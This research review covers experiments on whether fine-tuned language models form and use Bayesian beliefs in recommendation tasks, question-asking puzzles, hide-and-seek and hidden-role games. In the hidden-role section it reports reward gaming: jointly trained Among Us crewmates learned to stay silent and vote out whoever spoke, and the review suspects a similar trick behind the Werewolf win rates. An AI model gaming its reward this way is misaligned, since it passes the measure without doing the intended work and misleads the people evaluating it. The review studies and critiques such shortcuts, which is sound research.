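Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) probed the internals of the same models, mainly Gemma, in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The probes recovered the Assistant's beliefs more accurately from the copy trained by Bayesian teaching than from the copy trained on correct answers. Shuffling the earlier rounds did not significantly change either copy's recommendations, as Bayes' rule requires here.

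To test whether the models used these beliefs, the researchers averaged Gemma's activations over 500 cases in which the Assistant was confident about one preference, such as a liking for cheap flights. They then mixed this average into the activations for a new case. The recommendation should change if the new belief favors a different flight, and otherwise stay the same. The copy with Bayesian teaching behaved as expected 77% of the time, weighting both kinds of case equally. The other copy did so 52% of the time, close to chance. Adding a random vector of the same size barely changed the answers.

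Tsvilodub and colleagues also calculated the best recommendation from the beliefs that the probes found. For the copy with Bayesian teaching, this calculated recommendation agreed with the Assistant 86% of the time, compared with 84% for the model's own recommendation. For the other copy, the figures were 78% and 69%. Bayesian teaching therefore seems to have improved the internal beliefs and nearly closed the belief-action gap. They still do not call the model a genuine Bayesian decision maker, because its beliefs remain less accurate than the Assistant's and it only partly uses them.

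### Training a model to write its belief down

In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) tested whether a model learns more when the training examples include the teacher's belief. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a teacher, a Bayesian program, in three puzzles where the player asks questions to discover something hidden. Some copies of the model learned only the program's questions and answers, while others learned to write out the program's current belief first.

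| Puzzle | Actions only | Belief and action |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding hidden circuits | 92.0% solved | 92.7% solved |
| Recommending the user's favorite film | 8.5% correct | 34.5% correct |
| Guessing a secret word | 19.2 attempts | 3.4 attempts |

Writing out the belief made little difference for circuits, where the replies are parts of the answer, but it helped a lot when the player had to combine the replies. In the film puzzle, the copy that learned only actions had asked fairly useful questions. Li and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by giving its questions and the replies to an optimal program.

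Models trained on two of the puzzles did no better on the third than a model without this training. Qiu and colleagues did find transfer from flights to hotels and shopping, but those tasks all involve inferring preferences from choices, while the three puzzles hide different kinds of things and require different calculations. Both results fit a model that learns a procedure for one family of problems. Playing against an opponent who adapts is less similar to recommending flights than recommending hotels is, so Bayesian teaching may not transfer to it.

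### Training on actions in hide-and-seek

*Beyond Successful Play* reports training experiments on Qwen2.5-7B in hide-and-seek, with opponents that model how the player learns. The training data were 9,600 decisions from matches the model played against six opponents before fine-tuning. Each decision was labeled with the correct answer, meaning the best reply to the move the opponent actually made in that round.

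The researchers then ran new 50-round matches against the order-2 opponent, the most sophisticated of the six. As seeker, the model had averaged −13.5 before training and now averaged +2.3. Its average as hider improved from −14.4 to −1.2. Its win rate per round rose from about 37% to 52% as seeker and from about 36% to 49% as hider.

These are large gains, but choosing actions by coin toss would also score zero on average. Over the 20 matches used here, a coin-tosser's average would usually fall within about three points of zero, and both new scores are in that range. The model may even have learned to play this way from its training labels. If an opponent chooses each action about half the time, each action is also the best reply about half the time, and a model trained on those replies will tend to give both actions similar probabilities.

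The same model then played GPT-5.4, which it had not faced in training. It scored +1.9 as seeker but −14.7 as hider. A player choosing by tossing a coin would be very unlikely to score so badly, so the model's choices as hider must still have had patterns that GPT-5.4 could exploit.

The researchers tested beliefs on a second version, which had also learned to name the opponent's strategy and predict its next move. Its payoffs against the order-2 opponent also improved in both roles. On six recorded matches, its reports of what the opponent believed had an average squared error of 0.016, compared with 0.011 for always answering 0.5. The error in its forecasts of the opponent's action fell from 0.168 to 0.131, but always answering 0.5 gave an error of only 0.052.

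Further training that included the opponent's belief as a target lowered the error of the belief reports only to 0.015. Six matches is a small sample, and the test questions were in a different format from the training questions. But better play had clearly not made the belief reports accurate.

### Training on the opponent's probabilities

In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to state the probability that the opponent would choose action 1. The prompt gave the history and the opponent's type, learning parameters and starting state. The average squared error fell from 0.081 to 0.010, which corresponds to a drop in typical error from about 28 percentage points to 10. A constant guess had an average squared error of 0.059, or a typical error of about 24 points.

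When the researchers tested this model on new matches, its error was 0.012 with the opponent's details and 0.052 without them. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because after a few rounds even a perfect Bayesian could not be sure which opponent it was facing. But the trained predictor that outperformed GPT-5.4 had an error of 0.019 using histories alone on a different set of matches, so much of the error is probably avoidable.

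The researchers then continued training two copies of the model on the same examples in the same order. One copy always received the opponent's details, and the second received them only half the time. When both had to forecast from history alone, the second copy had an error of 0.034, about 32% lower than the first copy's 0.049.

The reduction was uneven. Forecasts improved for order-1 and order-2 opponents but got worse for order-0 opponents, which only track how often the player chooses each action. For order-2 opponents, the model's forecasts were not reliably better than a constant guess.

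A model that identified its opponent's type from the history should have improved against all three types, or at least not got worse. The opponents all had the same learning parameters, so the model mainly needed to work out which type it faced. The uneven result could also come from a model that learned a compromise forecast suited to the average of the three types, which would improve its predictions for some types and worsen them for others. It would help distinguish the two explanations to check whether the model's forecasts for different types diverge as evidence accumulates.

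Asking for more detail made the forecasts worse. Another copy learned to write out the opponent's full internal state, up to 37 numbers, before its forecast. Even excluding invalid answers, its error was 0.070, higher than the constant guess's error. Writing out the belief did help in the puzzles of Li and colleagues, where the model could check each step against the replies it had received. Here it had to update numbers it could not observe, and any mistake carried over to the next round.

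The researchers did not let these forecasting models play live matches. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to predict opponents' actual moves and used software to turn each prediction into a move. Against opponents of orders 3 to 5, which were not in the training data, the average payoff rose from −9.4 to +0.3. The improvement transferred to new opponents, but again only brought the payoff to about the level of a coin toss.

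### Rewarding predictions in hide-and-seek

The same study includes several reinforcement-learning runs, which started from the supervised version of Qwen2.5-7B. The longest run rewarded the model mainly for predicting the opponent's recorded move, with extra points for choosing the right reply. The model was not rewarded for winning matches.

After 600 updates, the fine-tuned model scored +38.3 as seeker and +33.4 as hider against the win-stay, lose-shift opponent. Its scores were +1.0 and +0.5 against the order-2 opponent, and −8.6 and −17.5 against GPT-5.4. The researchers have no scores for the starting model under the same conditions, so we cannot tell from these results how much the reinforcement learning added. Between updates 100 and 600, the model's clearest gain was against win-stay, lose-shift, which a player can beat with a simple habit. Its results as hider against GPT-5.4 got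 worse over the same period.

Another run rewarded the model for accurate probabilities, and its answers became consistent more than 99% of the time: the move it predicted followed from its probability, its reply suited that prediction, and its final action matched the reply. But its forecasts were worse than a constant guess, with an error of 0.117 compared with 0.078, and it lost 4.4 points per match. The researchers suggest the problem may have been that the training used one batch of recorded play while the model's own play was changing.

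In a short fine-tuning run that also rewarded accurate beliefs, the seeker's average score rose from −13.7 to −4.3, but its accuracy in predicting the opponent's move fell from 70% to 60%. There were only six matches per role, so these numbers are rough.

### Hidden-role games

Reward from play has been more informative in party games where players must find out who is secretly on the other side. In *Among Us*, a group of crewmates completes tasks while a hidden imposter tries to kill them. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to play a crewmate.

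Rewarding the model for winning and completing tasks made it win much more often, but it struggled to identify the imposter. Even when the researchers started from a version that could already identify the imposter, the model soon lost the ability and voted for every player with equal probability. Crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks, so the model could earn rewards without keeping its beliefs accurate.

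The researchers then added a training target for beliefs. Between messages, they asked each crewmate whom it would vote for and trained it to give the true imposter a higher probability. They also rewarded speakers whose messages raised the other crewmates' probability for the true imposter. Together, these changes doubled the win rate compared with training on the ordinary reward alone, and most of the gain came from the belief target.

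Teams can also win without inferring anything. When Sarkar and colleagues trained all the crewmates together, the crewmates sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke. They won almost every game this way, but an imposter who knew about this strategy could have stayed silent too. The researchers prevented the strategy by keeping one crewmate's parameters fixed.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also found that rewarding only wins gave unstable results. In Werewolf, where villagers try to find the hidden wolves, the average reward fell from a peak of about 0.88 to 0.38 by the end of training. Rewarding correct guesses about hidden roles worked better. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose during training from about 55% to 78% in Avalon, another hidden-role game, and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf.

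Fine-tuning improved Qwen2.5-7B most late in the game, when there was more evidence to use. On a score from 0 to 1 for identifying the wolves, the model went from 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day and from 0.34 to 0.75 on the third. This pattern suggests that it learned more than how many players are usually on each side, which could improve the score a little on its own. These figures come from the training runs, so a separate set of test games would make them more convincing.

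In Avalon, rewarding the model only for the game's result worked for one role, the assassin, who can win at the end by identifying the opponent playing Merlin. The model playing this role improved steadily and wrote much less during the game. Rewarding only the result seems to teach inference when winning depends directly on it.

Zhang and colleagues trained all the players on one side together, rewarding them for identifying roles and influencing votes. In six-player Werewolf, the trained side's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. This could reflect excellent inference, but training teammates together also produced the silent crewmates' trick. If trained villagers all speak in a recognizable way, the wolves will stand out, which would raise even the score for identifying them. Mixing in untrained teammates would test this.

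### Separating learned play from learned inference

Researchers first need a better control for payoffs. They could train one copy of a model on the correct replies and another on the same replies in shuffled order, then compare both with the starting model. If the shuffled copy's score in hide-and-seek also rises to about zero, the training has only made the model less predictable.

The next step is to find situations where a habit and a belief lead to different moves. For example, two histories could end with the same ten rounds but begin with rounds that reveal different types of opponent. A model that reacts only to recent moves will choose the same action in both, while one that has inferred the opponent's type should choose differently when the best replies differ. The opponents should also have learning parameters that were not in the training data, so that the model can't succeed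 by recognizing a familiar opponent.

The right comparison for a model's forecasts is a Bayesian predictor that sees the same history and has to infer the opponent's type. A constant guess is easy to beat, and a predictor that already knows the type has information the model lacks. If training moves the model's forecasts towards the Bayesian predictor's for every type of opponent, and they stay accurate when the model's own moves shape the history, inference becomes the more likely explanation for the improvement.

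Researchers would still have to show that the model uses what it infers. They could adapt the method of Tsvilodub and colleagues by changing the model's internal belief about its opponent and checking whether its move changes only when the best response does. Replacing a stated belief with a correct one or with one from another match, as *Beyond Successful Play* did with GPT-5.4, tests whether the content of the belief matters. In a short reinforcement-learning run on Qwen2.5-7B, swapping correct beliefs for ones from other matches changed about 10% of the moves, but the correct beliefs did not clearly improve forecasts.

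Testing models on new games would show how general the skill is. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models on wins and losses in three hidden-role games and tests them on three others, including The Chameleon. Asking the models for their beliefs during the new games, as well as counting wins, would show whether inference transfers or just a persuasive way of talking.
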